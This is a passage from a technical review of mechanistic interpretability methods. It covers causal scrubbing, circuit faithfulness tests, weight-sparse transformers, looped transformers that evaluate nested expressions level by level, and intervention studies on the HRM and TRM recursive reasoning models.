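Redwood Research conceded that the most detailed version has a higher loss than a constant predictor but defended it as meaningful. The aim is to explain why the network makes the guesses it does, so the baseline for knowing nothing should keep those guesses but break their connection to the input. Scrubbing also preserves the network's extreme confidence, so every mistake adds a lot to the loss. Redwood expected that simply rescaling the scrubbed network's confidence would bring the loss well below the constant predictor's.

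The accuracies support this defence. The most detailed version is right 82 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for always answering "unbalanced", so its high loss must come partly from overconfidence. But the effect of rescaling was only predicted, and 82 percent is well below the network's 99.99 percent. Redwood Research also cautioned that loss recovered isn't very meaningful as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing explanations. A score of 72 percent doesn't mean that researchers understand 72 percent of the network, and it isn't comparable with a score from a task that has a different baseline. Reporting the accuracy and the constant predictor's loss alongside the score would prevent most of these misunderstandings.

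### How a wrong explanation can pass

Averages can hide errors that cancel. Suppose a program adds several numbers, the last of which is always 1 or -1, but its answer is always 2 too high. According to a false explanation, the last number is irrelevant, so scrubbing replaces it at random. Half the time nothing changes and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time a -1 replaces a 1, which corrects the answer, and a quarter of the time a 1 replaces a -1, which raises the error to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false explanation recovers 100 percent of the loss. Comparing individual answers before and after scrubbing exposes the problem, because half of them change. Cancellation is more likely when a network makes many mistakes, since replacements can then improve more of its answers.

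Scrubbing also can't distinguish two procedures that give the same result on every input tested, unless the explanation divides them into steps. For positive numbers, checking whether 1/x is less than 1/y is the same as checking whether x is greater than y, so an explanation that treats the whole comparison as one step passes under either description. The difference matters if the network later receives negative numbers. When x = -1 and y = 1, for example, only the first condition is true.

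Once an explanation specifies intermediate steps, scrubbing can tell it apart from many rivals. One experiment used a program that computes ((a + b) + c) + d and tested all 24 orderings of the four inputs. Swapping a and b had no effect on the loss because both orders produce the same intermediate sums. Other changes raised the loss, and raised it more when more intermediate sums were wrong.

The same kind of test would suit the arithmetic GRU of Hupkes and colleagues. On the cumulative account, only the running total of 10 and the signs matter just after the 7 in (8 - ((5 - 7) - 2)). An experimenter could assemble a hidden state for that point, taking the part that carries the total from a run on "(4 + 6", the part that carries the signs from a run on "(3 - ((2 - 9", and everything else from an unrelated expression. After processing the remaining symbols, the GRU should still output 12.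 We would not expect that answer from a GRU that stored 8 and -2 separately.

Making an explanation more specific can raise its score for the wrong reason. When Redwood Research divided each input to head 2.1 into several terms and drew a separate string for each, the score rose from 77 to 84 percent. They didn't consider this a real improvement, because mixing terms from several strings diluted the misleading signals. An explanation that allows the terms to come from different strings should also hold when they come from the same one. They suggest letting an adversary choose the most damaging replacements that the explanation permits. The adversary needs limits, because otherwise it could make a correct explanation fail by exploiting random noise in individual examples.

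### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Many explanations are circuits, or subsets of a network's components and the connections between them. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the network's behaviour, complete if it includes everything that contributes to that behaviour, and minimal if it includes nothing unnecessary.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had few connections and such circuits would be easier to find. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then used a pruning program to search for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at or below 0.15 when every other node was frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than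 those in dense networks with similar overall performance.

The pruning procedure tests faithfulness because it keeps the circuit and ablates the rest. To test completeness, Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit, which severely damaged performance on the tasks. A minimality test removes parts of the circuit to check whether each one makes a difference. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal statistical tests to six published circuits. The circuit for completing Python documentation passed the minimality test, but two others could lose 20 percent of their connections and still approximate the model almost as well.

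For a compositional task, researchers can also test whether the network handles the subtasks separately. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, trained networks to find the odd one out among four images, three of which showed one shape inside another and touching it. They searched for a subnetwork that could judge "inside" but not "touching", then removed it from the full network. The removal should harm "inside" and largely spare "touching" if the network had combined two separate solutions, but harm both equally if it had learned only a template for the combination. Across vision and language tasks, many networks had separable parts, although most did not divide the task perfectly. To run the same experiment on the bracket checker, researchers would remove the heads that test for equal counts and check whether the network still catches strings that fail only the other test.

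However, a circuit can pass all three tests and still contain the wrong component. Suppose a network normally uses components A and B, but has a backup, C, that takes over when B is switched off. A researcher proposes that the circuit is A and C. This circuit works when the researcher sets B to zero, because C takes over. Removing A and C from the intact network destroys the behaviour, because B can't produce it without A. Removing either A or C from the circuit also destroys the behaviour. Replacing B's activity with its activity on another, randomly chosen input would reveal the mistake, because B would then stay switched on and supply the wrong information.

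This is one reason Redwood Research prefers resampling activations to setting them to zero or to their average. Both alternatives can also create internal states that never occur in normal operation. Gao and colleagues accept that average activations are an imperfect substitute and that some version of causal scrubbing will eventually be necessary.

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from February 2026, found examples of such problems in language tasks. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a sentence opening with a name. The replication also tested a nonsense version, in which the correct answer was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female name. The network had never learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95 percent accuracy. The nonsense rule was harder to fit than the real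 task, which needed only about 10 nodes.

The pruned networks sometimes also worked differently from the originals. In one, an attention head that normally attended back to the name now spread its attention evenly over all the words. The pruned network still worked because its remaining nodes responded strongly only to names. Part of the problem is that transformers rescale their activations, so after pruning, a weak signal from a few remaining nodes can become strong enough to determine the answer. Preventing this rescaling led to much larger circuits.

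In another experiment, the correct pronoun depended on the first of two names, but the pruning examples always paired a male name with a female one. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required loss, but many of these circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender, even though the original network was right on 81 percent of those sentences. The replication zeroed pruned nodes, which gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits than Gao and colleagues' method, and it didn't examine their circuit for nested lists. Its results are evidence against trusting the pruning procedure on its own.

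### Predicting mistakes on new inputs

The nested-list circuit passes a more demanding test, because it predicts when the intact network will fail. The network's task is to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. Gao and colleagues describe the circuit in three steps:

1. Detect: each opening bracket activates a detector.
2. Average: an attention head averages the detector's activation over all the symbols so far and records the result as the nesting depth.
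3. Threshold: a second attention head produces a double closing bracket if the average is high enough.

An average measures how common opening brackets are, not how many there are. Two opening brackets in 40 symbols and one in 20 both give an average of 0.05, so a circuit that only has the average can't tell the longer nested list from the shorter flat one.

This leads to two predictions. A long nested list should dilute the average until the network closes it with only one bracket. A stray opening bracket before a flat list, for example in a comment, should raise the average and make the network close the list with two brackets. Gao and colleagues confirmed both. The failures on long lists closely followed the decline in recorded depth, and they occurred in both the full network and the pruned circuit.

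The bracket checker also averages over brackets, but it compares the result with 0.5. Equal counts give exactly 0.5 at any length, so dilution doesn't cause the same failure. But if one closing bracket in a balanced string is replaced with an opening one, p at the first bracket is 0.75 for a string of four brackets and only 0.525 for a string of 40. If the network computes p with a fixed amount of noise, it should therefore miss small imbalances more often in long strings. A network that counted whole brackets with the same noise at every length would not show this pattern.

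Correctly predicting failures is strong evidence for an explanation because the fitting procedure doesn't guarantee that those predictions will be right, but it doesn't identify every step. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse networks. Those models may contain the same circuit or a different one that also averages over the context. Any rival explanation with an averaging step leads to the same prediction about long lists.

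### Several explanations for one network

Even exhaustive testing can fail to single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, examined networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One procedure for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether only the first is true or only the second is.

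The researchers found many circuits that reproduced XOR without error, each of which had several valid interpretations as a sequence of logical steps. They also started from two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to test each against the network. Both matched it perfectly, each at more than one location. The researchers obtained these results by searching groups of neurons, without the unrestricted nonlinear maps that can match any network to any algorithm.

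Two explanations can coexist if they answer different questions or simplify the network to different degrees. Méloux and colleagues therefore fixed both the question and the type of simplification, and called explanations incompatible if they proposed different procedures or placed the same procedure in different parts of the network.

Such coincidences are likely with XOR because it has only four possible inputs. An intermediate true-or-false value can therefore follow only 16 patterns, and a group of neurons has a good chance of matching one of them. Nested arithmetic has far more inputs, and its intermediate values range widely, which should eliminate many accidental matches. But larger networks offer more places to find a match, and the number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size in these experiments.

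In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After seeing the words A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, a model had to copy D. They varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits differed between word-frequency groups, which could suggest that the models copy rare and common words differently.

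Further tests found no reliable evidence of this. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one group also helped on the others. Connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. The models' internal states from one group could also replace those from another. Repeating the extraction with new words from the same group gave different circuits, too. The extraction program apparently picks one of many sets of connections that perform the same function.

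A negative result like this needs evidence that the tests can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of them, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the circuit tests found a difference. The tests could still have missed very small effects, or specialisation at particular word positions or in features within a component. Copying a word also involves no nesting, so the result may not apply to composition.

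They also found that a common way of testing faithfulness overstates it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections outside the proposed circuit. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, compared circuits produced by different but defensible analysis choices and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. The two results are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly changed the words and kept the method fixed. Different samples of words may lead to equivalent circuits even if different methods don't. Either way, a single extracted circuit is weak evidence, and repeating the analysis with other samples and reasonable settings shows which parts are stable.

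### When two explanations differ only in description

Part of the apparent conflict comes from treating a circuit as the mechanism itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses "mechanism" for the activations and transformations that produce a behaviour, and "circuit" for a way to describe them. So two different circuits can describe the same mechanism, just as two maps of a city can leave out different streets.

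*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formalizes this idea. One interpretation can correspond to many circuits and one circuit to many interpretations, so comparing them one by one makes little sense. The paper instead compares the whole families of circuits that implement each interpretation. But the more detail an interpretation leaves out, the more circuits can implement it, and the harder it is to establish that two interpretations are equivalent.

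To tell two explanations apart, researchers can look for an experiment where the two predict different results. No such experiment exists for the eight mirror-image versions of the two-dimensional tree network, because they differ only in how we label and orient the coordinates. The recursive and cumulative strategies, by contrast, are rivals, because swapping the value each one stores should lead to different answers. Circuits that are interchangeable on familiar inputs are harder to judge, because they may behave differently on new ones, as the pruned pronoun circuits did. They should also pass the comparison on deeper nesting before researchers treat them as equivalent.

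A difference between two explanations can also matter for one purpose and not for another. In the bracket checker, the depth at any position equals m(1 - 2p), where m is the number of brackets from there to the end. Once we know m, we can calculate depth from proportion or proportion from depth, so either gives the right answer. They predict different mistakes, though, because a single misplaced bracket changes the depth by 2 whatever the string's length, but changes the proportion less in longer strings. We can therefore use either description to explain the correct answers, but have to choose between them to explain the errors.

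A false explanation is less likely to pass several tests than one, because the tests fail in different ways and no single test rules out every wrong explanation. Control tasks and substitution accuracy can serve as further checks.

| Criterion | Test | What a pass shows | A false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Keep the circuit and ablate everything else | The circuit can produce the behaviour by itself | A 30-node circuit for a nonsense rule that the network never learned |
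| Completeness | Ablate the circuit and keep everything else | The rest of the network can't produce the behaviour alone | A circuit with a backup component in place of the one normally used |
| Minimality | Remove parts of the circuit one at a time | Each part matters within the circuit | The same backup circuit, since it fails without the backup |
| Matching causes | Swap internal states and compare with a symbolic model | The swapped states have the predicted effects | Two different procedures that both match one XOR network |
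| Whole explanation | Make every replacement the explanation permits | Average performance doesn't depend on the details left out | The faulty adder, where errors cancel after scrubbing |
| New errors | Work out where the network should fail and try those inputs | The explanation holds beyond the examples used to find it | A rival with the same averaging step, which predicts the same failures on long lists |

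## Looped transformers that evaluate one nesting level per pass

Ito and colleagues designed a looped transformer that evaluates a bracketed expression one nesting level at a time. On each pass, its single layer works out every innermost bracket and rewrites the expression with the results in place. For example, (8 - ((5 - 7) - 2)) becomes (8 - (-2 - 2)), then (8 - -4), then 12. Each pass removes the deepest level of brackets, so the number of passes equals the depth of the expression. The model doesn't need a stack, because the parts it hasn't evaluated yet stay where they are.

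### What happens in a pass

The Boolean version has seven symbols: the two brackets, 1, 0, ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ∼ (not). Each is a vector of seven numbers with a single one in it. A position can also be blank, which means all zeros. The state between passes is therefore itself an expression that a person can read. Each pass has five steps:

1. Count brackets from the left, adding 1 for an opening bracket and subtracting 1 for a closing one. Do the same from the right with the signs reversed. The mask P is 1 wherever either count equals the highest value found anywhere, and 0 elsewhere.
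2. Treat each unbroken run of masked positions as a separate cluster.
3. Within each cluster, use attention to add up the vectors of the operator and its operands at the operator's position.
4. Pass this total through a small feedforward network, which acts as a look-up table and returns the result.
5. Write the results into the masked positions and leave the others unchanged.

If X is the current state and Y is the output of step 4, the last step is

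X′ = P ⊙ Y + (1 - P) ⊙ X

The table follows ((1 ∨ 0) ∧ (∼ 0)) through two passes.

| | ( | ( | 1 | ∨ | 0 | ) | ∧ | ( | ∼ | 0 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count from the left | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Count from the right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mask in pass 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
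| State after pass 1 | ( | | | 1 | | | ∧ | | 1 | | | ) |
| Mask in pass 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| State after pass 2 | | | | | | | 1 | | | | | |

The network needs both counts because the left-to-right count has already dropped at the closing bracket, and the right-to-left count excludes the opening bracket. In pass 1, the mask has two runs, separated by the ∧. The total at the ∨ contains one 1, one 0 and the ∨, and the look-up table returns 1 for this combination. The total at the ∼ contains a 0 and the ∼, which also gives 1. Only one pair of brackets is left, so in pass 2 both counts peak at 1 and the mask covers the whole expression. The total now contains two 1s and an ∧, which gives 1. The network stops when no brackets remain.

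Ito and colleagues proved that these hand-set weights give the right answer at any nesting depth. Each pass preserves the value of the expression and lowers its depth by one, so the result follows by induction.

### Learning the weights

They then trained the same architecture from random weights. Judging by the layer sizes, 7 of the 280 parameters in the Boolean network set how much each symbol adds to the bracket count, 56 control the attention, and the other 217 belong to the look-up network. The architecture fixes the running counts, the mask, the clusters and the write-back rule.

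During training, the network rounds the counting weights to -1, 0 or 1 and the attention weights to 0 or 1. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the network is trained with a straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding during backpropagation. Training with a common alternative, the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation, was much less stable and didn't reliably reach an exact solution.

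The training sets contained every Boolean and arithmetic expression of depth 1 or 2. For ListOps, they contained all 4,400 expressions of depth 1 and a fresh sample of 8,800 of depth 2 in each epoch. The number of passes always matched the depth. The target was the answer at the position of the outermost operator and a blank everywhere else. No target specified the state after the first pass on a depth-2 expression, but depth-1 expressions take only one pass, so training on them in effect taught the network what a pass should do.

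| Task | Parameters | Seeds that converged | Accuracy at depths 3 to 30 | Longest test expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean formulas | 280 | 9 of 10 | 100% | 7,441 symbols |
| Arithmetic modulo 10 | 924 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 18,085 symbols |
| ListOps, up to 3 items per list | 4,416 | 9 of 10 | 100% | 41,389 symbols |

The researchers adjusted ListOps by adding a blank after every closing bracket. Its operators come before their operands, so two inner lists can sit side by side, and without the blank their clusters would merge.

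The learned networks recovered the hand-set counting weights exactly, but their attention weights often differed from the hand-set ones. Some of these differences are trivial, because the query and key matrices affect the result only through their product, which stays the same if the columns of both are reordered in the same way. The look-up network can also adapt if attention delivers a different mix of symbols.

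The comparisons with other networks are less conclusive. On arithmetic and ListOps, only one of five ordinary looped transformers with each type of position code fitted the training depths in the time allowed, so the reported collapse at greater depths is based on very few runs. CRvNN, a continuous recursive network with 521,611 parameters, fitted ListOps better, but its average accuracy over five seeds fell from 96 percent at depth 2 to 67 percent at depth 3 and 17 percent at depth 10. Ito and colleagues didn't remove the mask, the clusters or the rounding one at a time, so we can't tell which of them the exact generalisation depends on.

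### Why the generalisation is exact

Once the counting weights are right, deeper expressions add no new cases. Every cluster the network processes contains a pair of brackets, an operator, its operands and perhaps some blanks, which add nothing to the total. Boolean formulas allow only eight totals, three each for ∧ and ∨ and two for ∼, and all of them occur at depth 1. A network that handles these eight cases correctly and keeps blanks blank will therefore be right at depth 30 or 300. The test at depth 30 confirms that the program runs as intended but adds little to what we could work out from the weights.

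The training set includes depth-2 examples so that the networks learn the counting weights. If all seven weights were zero, every position would tie for the highest count and the mask would cover the whole expression. That happens to be correct at depth 1 but fails at depth 2, where the network has to leave the outer operator alone until the second pass. Out of 3⁷ = 2,187 possible settings, the networks found the one that counts brackets. They learned this step through training, though it is small compared with the stages the researchers built in.

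The design also restricts what the network can compute. Attention adds up the contents of a bracket without regard to their order, and the proof assumes that this order doesn't affect the result. That holds for "and", "or", addition, multiplication and the ListOps operations, but not for subtraction. The network would give (5 - 3) and (3 - 5) the same answer because they contain the same symbols. To learn the arithmetic language of Hupkes and colleagues, it would need some way to tell left from right, such as the separate projections WL and WR in their tree network. It would also need a separate symbol for every intermediate value, and in that language the values have no upper limit.

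Inputs must also be fully bracketed. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that their network counts brackets instead of inferring structure, so it can't handle sentences, whose phrases aren't bracketed. It doesn't directly support procedures such as long addition either, where a carry may have to pass through every column.

For these reasons, the success of the trained networks is little evidence of whether an ordinary looped transformer would evaluate expressions level by level. Their architecture allows hardly any other procedure. By contrast, Hupkes and colleagues found that their GRU kept something like a running total even though its architecture did not require one.

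### A test case for interpretability methods

A network with known stages is still useful for checking the methods in earlier sections, because we can work out in advance what each method should find. After pass 1 on ((1 ∨ 0) ∧ (∼ 0)), the value of the first bracket is stored only at the position of the ∨. Replacing the vector there with the one from a run on ((0 ∨ 0) ∧ (∼ 0)) should change the answer from 1 to 0. Replacing the vector at any other position in the bracket should have no effect.

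Researchers can also use the network to check interpretability methods for false positives. After pass 1, ((1 ∨ 0) ∧ (∼ 0)) and ((1 ∨ 1) ∧ (∼ 0)) have identical states, so any method that appears to recover the original operands from that state must be getting them from another source. Researchers could test methods for comparing explanations on the nine Boolean networks that converged, which have the same stages but may have different attention weights.

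This test is easier than one on a trained network, though, because trained networks rarely give each symbol its own coordinate and usually keep small traces of information they no longer need. Sutter and colleagues' proof that flexible maps can match any algorithm to any network doesn't apply here, because it assumes that no two inputs share a hidden state. Ito and colleagues note that their network can also run on dense vectors made by applying an orthogonal map to the one-hot ones. Using those vectors would make the test harder, but distributed alignment search should be able to recover the original axes.

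### The Neural Data Router

An earlier network left more of the procedure to training. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Neural Data Router*, modified a transformer whose layers all share the same weights. Their first change was a copy gate:

h′ = g ⊙ u + (1 - g) ⊙ h

Here h is the old vector at a position, u is the proposed new one and g is a vector of gates. This has the same form as the later write-back rule of Ito and colleagues, but here the network learns when to open the gates, whereas their rule calculates the mask from the bracket counts. The gates start almost closed, so a position's content changes little until the network learns to open them.

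The second change, geometric attention, favours the nearest match. Each position i gives every other position j a matching score Pᵢⱼ between 0 and 1, and the attention weight is

Aᵢⱼ = Pᵢⱼ ∏ (1 - Pᵢₖ)

where the product covers all positions k that are closer to i than j is. If the two nearest candidates both score 0.9, the first gets a weight of 0.9 and the second only 0.09. This helps an operator find its own arguments instead of similar ones further away.

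Csordás and colleagues trained the network on expressions up to depth 5 and tested it at depths 7 and 8. It reached 98 percent on arithmetic modulo 10 and 99 percent on ListOps, compared with at most 82 and 90 percent for the other networks they tried. They made sure that the answer to each ListOps example depended on all its levels.

They also followed the attention heads through a ListOps expression that adds up five items, two of which are medians (MED). The second MED, over 8, 5 and 8, can be computed immediately. The first takes a 7 and the result of a MIN. That MIN takes 1, 7, 4 and the result of a MAX whose largest digit is 9, so the MAX has to be computed first.

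One head seemed to link arguments to their operators. At step 1 (counting from 0), another head copied the 9 to MAX, and at step 2 a third head copied the 8 to the second MED. The result of MAX became an argument of MIN at step 3, and the result of MIN arrived at step 6. At step 7, two heads gathered the 1 and the 7 for the first MED. The network therefore worked outwards from the innermost lists, but each level took several steps.

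The router also used a different order from the later network. It started with both MAX, at the fourth level of nesting, and the second MED, at the second level, because their arguments were ready. A network that always evaluates the deepest brackets first would not reach that MED until its third pass. Both orders need four rounds here, but they produce different intermediate states. If an experimenter swaps the value of the second MED after one round and the swap has no effect, the network may still be evaluating the expression level by level, starting with the deepest brackets.

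Nobody assigned jobs to the router's heads, so these stages are closer to a discovery. The evidence for them comes mostly from reading attention and gate plots for individual examples, which show where information could flow but not whether later steps use it. Csordás and colleagues also found some of the same attention patterns in an ordinary transformer with relative position codes, so these patterns may not require the special design.

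### What each pass does in less constrained networks

The training objective can also impose stages. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a looped transformer on sets of equations in which some variables depend on others. After pass t, the loss penalised errors in every variable that takes at most t steps to compute. The network also converted its state to discrete symbols between passes, and training included deliberate errors for it to correct. The network trained on problems with up to 32 variables and solved nearly all of those with up to 128. Without the conversion to symbols, accuracy declined slowly on larger problems, which the researchers attribute to noise building up from pass to pass.

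Training therefore specified what each pass should achieve, but not how the network should do it. Altabaa and colleagues found that, within a pass, the network copies values in two steps. The first layer fetches the names of the variables that an equation needs, and the second uses those names to fetch their values.

With less guidance in training, the link between passes and nesting levels is weaker. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained a looped transformer on Boolean expressions with one to eight levels of nesting, using a random number of passes from 4 to 16 and a loss on the final answer only. With enough passes, the network was more than 90 percent accurate at depth 14. But accuracy at a given depth rose gradually with the number of passes, rather than jumping at a particular pass.

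In another task from the same study, the network had to decide whether a path leads from one node of a graph to another, and a mask prevented information from crossing more than one edge per pass. Up to eight edges, the network solved a path of N edges with N passes and was at chance with N - 1, which follows from the mask. Chen suggests that accuracy on the Boolean task rises gradually instead because nothing there prevents a pass from reaching several levels at once. That explanation is plausible, but the accuracy figures don't show what the state contains after each pass.

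Chen also found that supervising every pass hurt performance on the graph task. Chen required the final answer after every pass, including passes that couldn't yet have the necessary information. The network then scored 65 to 70 percent on paths of 12 edges after a single pass, evidently by guessing from other features of the graph, and it dropped to chance on paths of 10 edges regardless of the number of passes. Altabaa and colleagues, whose results seem to contradict Chen's, required only values that were already computable.

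Ordinary transformers, which have a fixed number of layers with separate weights, might instead evaluate one level per layer. He (2025), in *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, applied a GPT-2 classifier's output layer to its hidden states at each layer and reported that the right answer appeared later for deeper Boolean expressions. The published examples only partly support this, because the main jump towards the right answer came at layer 5 of 6 for every depth from 3 to 5. Models with four and eight layers also lost accuracy at the same rate as expressions got deeper, to within one percentage point, which wouldn't happen if the number of layers set the limit. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) similarly found, in 120 training runs on nested plans, that the depth a transformer could resolve in one call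 followed the depth of its training examples, whether it had 2 layers or 12.

He then moved the loop outside the network. One GPT-2 model finds the parts of a written expression that are ready to evaluate, a second replaces them with their values, and the shorter expression goes back to the first. This is again depth reduction, with the intermediate results written out as readable text.

Studies that look inside a loop after each pass have mostly used tasks without nesting. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained looped transformers to follow eight links from node to node, with a loss on the final answer only, and read out a prediction after every pass. The prediction advanced mostly one node per pass in one case and mostly two in another. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that many looped language models settle into a constant cycle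 in which each layer's attention pattern stays the same from pass to pass. A network still working outwards through nested brackets couldn't be in such a cycle, because its attention would have to shift at each new level.

According to *Inside the Loop* (2026), earlier work hasn't settled whether a loop runs a step-by-step algorithm or imitates a deeper network with separate weights, partly because ordinary text has no correct intermediate states to compare with. Nested expressions do have such states, so an investigator could fit probes to a network like Chen's for the value of every bracket after every pass, then swap those values between runs. If the network evaluates one level per pass, each bracket's value should start to affect the answer exactly one pass after the values inside it.

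## Recursive reasoning models that refine a hidden solution

Several studies from 2026 examine the internal workings of recursive networks that solve grid puzzles. They mainly study the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025. HRM fills in Sudokus, finds routes through mazes and attempts ARC-AGI puzzles, in which it must infer from a few examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

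None of these puzzles is a nested expression. Sudoku, for example, only requires that each digit occur once in every row, column and 3 × 3 box. People can fill in the cells in many orders, so there is no correct intermediate value to probe for after, say, the third pass. The candidate stages are therefore steps in which the network refines a draft of the whole answer.

### Two hidden states

HRM has 27 million parameters and keeps two hidden states, each with a vector of 512 numbers for every cell of the grid. If x is the encoded puzzle, the network updates its fast state z_L and its slow state z_H as follows:

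z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H + z_L)

In HRM, f_L and f_H are separate four-layer transformers. Two fast updates and one slow update make a cycle, and two cycles make a segment. The network runs up to 16 segments, carrying both states from one to the next. After each segment, an output layer can read a complete answer from the slow state. L and H stand for low-level and high-level, because HRM's designers meant the fast state for detailed computation and the slow state for abstract planning, by analogy with the brain.

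Training compares the answer after every segment with the finished solution, a method called deep supervision. Backpropagation covers only the last fast update and the last slow update of each segment. The justification is that the states should by then have reached a fixed point, which further updates leave unchanged.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, doubted that HRM reaches a fixed point after so few updates, and she designed the simpler Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It has a draft answer y and a latent state z, and a single two-layer network f updates both:

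z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

A segment repeats this cycle three times, and training backpropagates through all of the last cycle. Because f has the same weights in both lines, only its input distinguishes the two jobs. The input includes the puzzle x in the first line but not in the second.

On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles with 1,000 training examples before augmentation, a TRM with 5 million parameters solved 87.4 percent and HRM solved 55.0 percent. Training TRM with HRM's shortcut lowered its accuracy to 56.5 percent. Using separate networks for the two updates instead doubled the number of parameters and lowered accuracy to 82.4 percent.

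Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that the slow state encodes the current solution and the fast state holds the reasoning that led to it, much like a written chain of thought. She therefore rejects the hierarchical interpretation of the two states. When she applied the output layer to each state on a Sudoku, only the slow state gave a recognisable solution. *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) explains that training pushes the slow state to encode the current solution because the loss applies to the answer read from that state.

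### Loops matter more than the hierarchy

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) is the most detailed study of HRM's internals. Rodrigues and Kang first compared the published HRM with four networks of similar size that they trained on the same Sudoku data. Two were looped transformers with a single hidden state and 16 passes. The other two were a transformer that ran once and a GRU that read the grid as a sequence.

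The better of the two looped transformers solved 51.4 percent of 500 test puzzles, and the other solved 48.4 percent. The one-pass transformer never solved more than 0.4 percent, and the GRU solved none. Rodrigues and Kang report that the better looped transformer slightly outperformed HRM. That ranking is fragile because they chose the looped transformer's best training checkpoint by its score on the test puzzles, and its other checkpoints solved between 25.4 and 34.4 percent. The gap between the looped and one-pass transformers is far too large for the choice of checkpoint to explain.

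An analysis by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, is consistent with this. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau's summary, supervising many segments instead of one raised HRM's accuracy from 19 to 39 percent, and the two-state recursion inside each segment raised it from 35.7 to 39.0 percent.

A second state can still be useful without a hierarchy. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that a plain single-state version of TRM overfitted, reaching more than 99 percent accuracy on training data but only 52.5 to 57.4 percent on test data. The paper's explanation is that the second state, y, changes slowly and with a delay, which acts as regularisation. If so, the slow state would be helping with training rather than planning.

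### Zeroing, freezing and swapping the states

Rodrigues and Kang then intervened on one state at a time. They scored Sudoku by the share of the 81 cells that were correct, and mazes by the share of outputs with a valid path from start to goal. Without interventions, the scores were 81.8 percent for Sudoku and 92 to 94 percent for mazes. The table shows the change in percentage points, with segments numbered from 0 to 15.

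| Intervention | Sudoku, slow state | Sudoku, fast state | Maze, slow state | Maze, fast state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero in every segment | -19.3 | -19.3 | -32.5 | -8.5 |
| Set to zero in segment 15 only | -26.0 | Loss of 1.0 at most | -38.5 | Loss of 4.5 at most |
| Freeze from segment 4 on | -2.0 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Swap in another puzzle's state at segment 4 | -60.6 | -2.3 | -0.8 | -43.2 |
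| Swap in another puzzle's state at segment 15 | -66.7 | -0.1 | -26 | -43 to -56 |

In Sudoku, the slow state carries the solution. Accuracy was 78.3 percent before the swaps, and replacing the slow state in the last segment with one from another puzzle left only 11.6 percent of cells correct. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree in about one cell in nine, or 11 percent, so the original puzzle apparently had almost no effect on the output. Rodrigues and Kang found that the answers moved towards the other puzzle's constraints and overwrote some of the given digits.

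The swap at segment 4 is more surprising. The network had 11 more segments to recover and received the correct clues again at every fast update, yet it finished with fewer than 18 percent of cells right. It seems to have much more trouble recovering from a wrong draft than from a blank one, since setting the slow state to zero at segment 12, with only three segments left, lowered accuracy by just 13.0 points.

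Freezing the slow state from segment 1 lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, so later updates improve the draft, though the network reaches most of its accuracy early. Rodrigues and Kang also moved slow states between segments of the same run. Putting a late state into segment 2 raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points, and putting the state from segment 10 into segments 13 to 15 lowered it by 0.2 to 0.6 points. These transplants in effect add or remove a few segments, so their small effects suggest that extra segments alone would help little.

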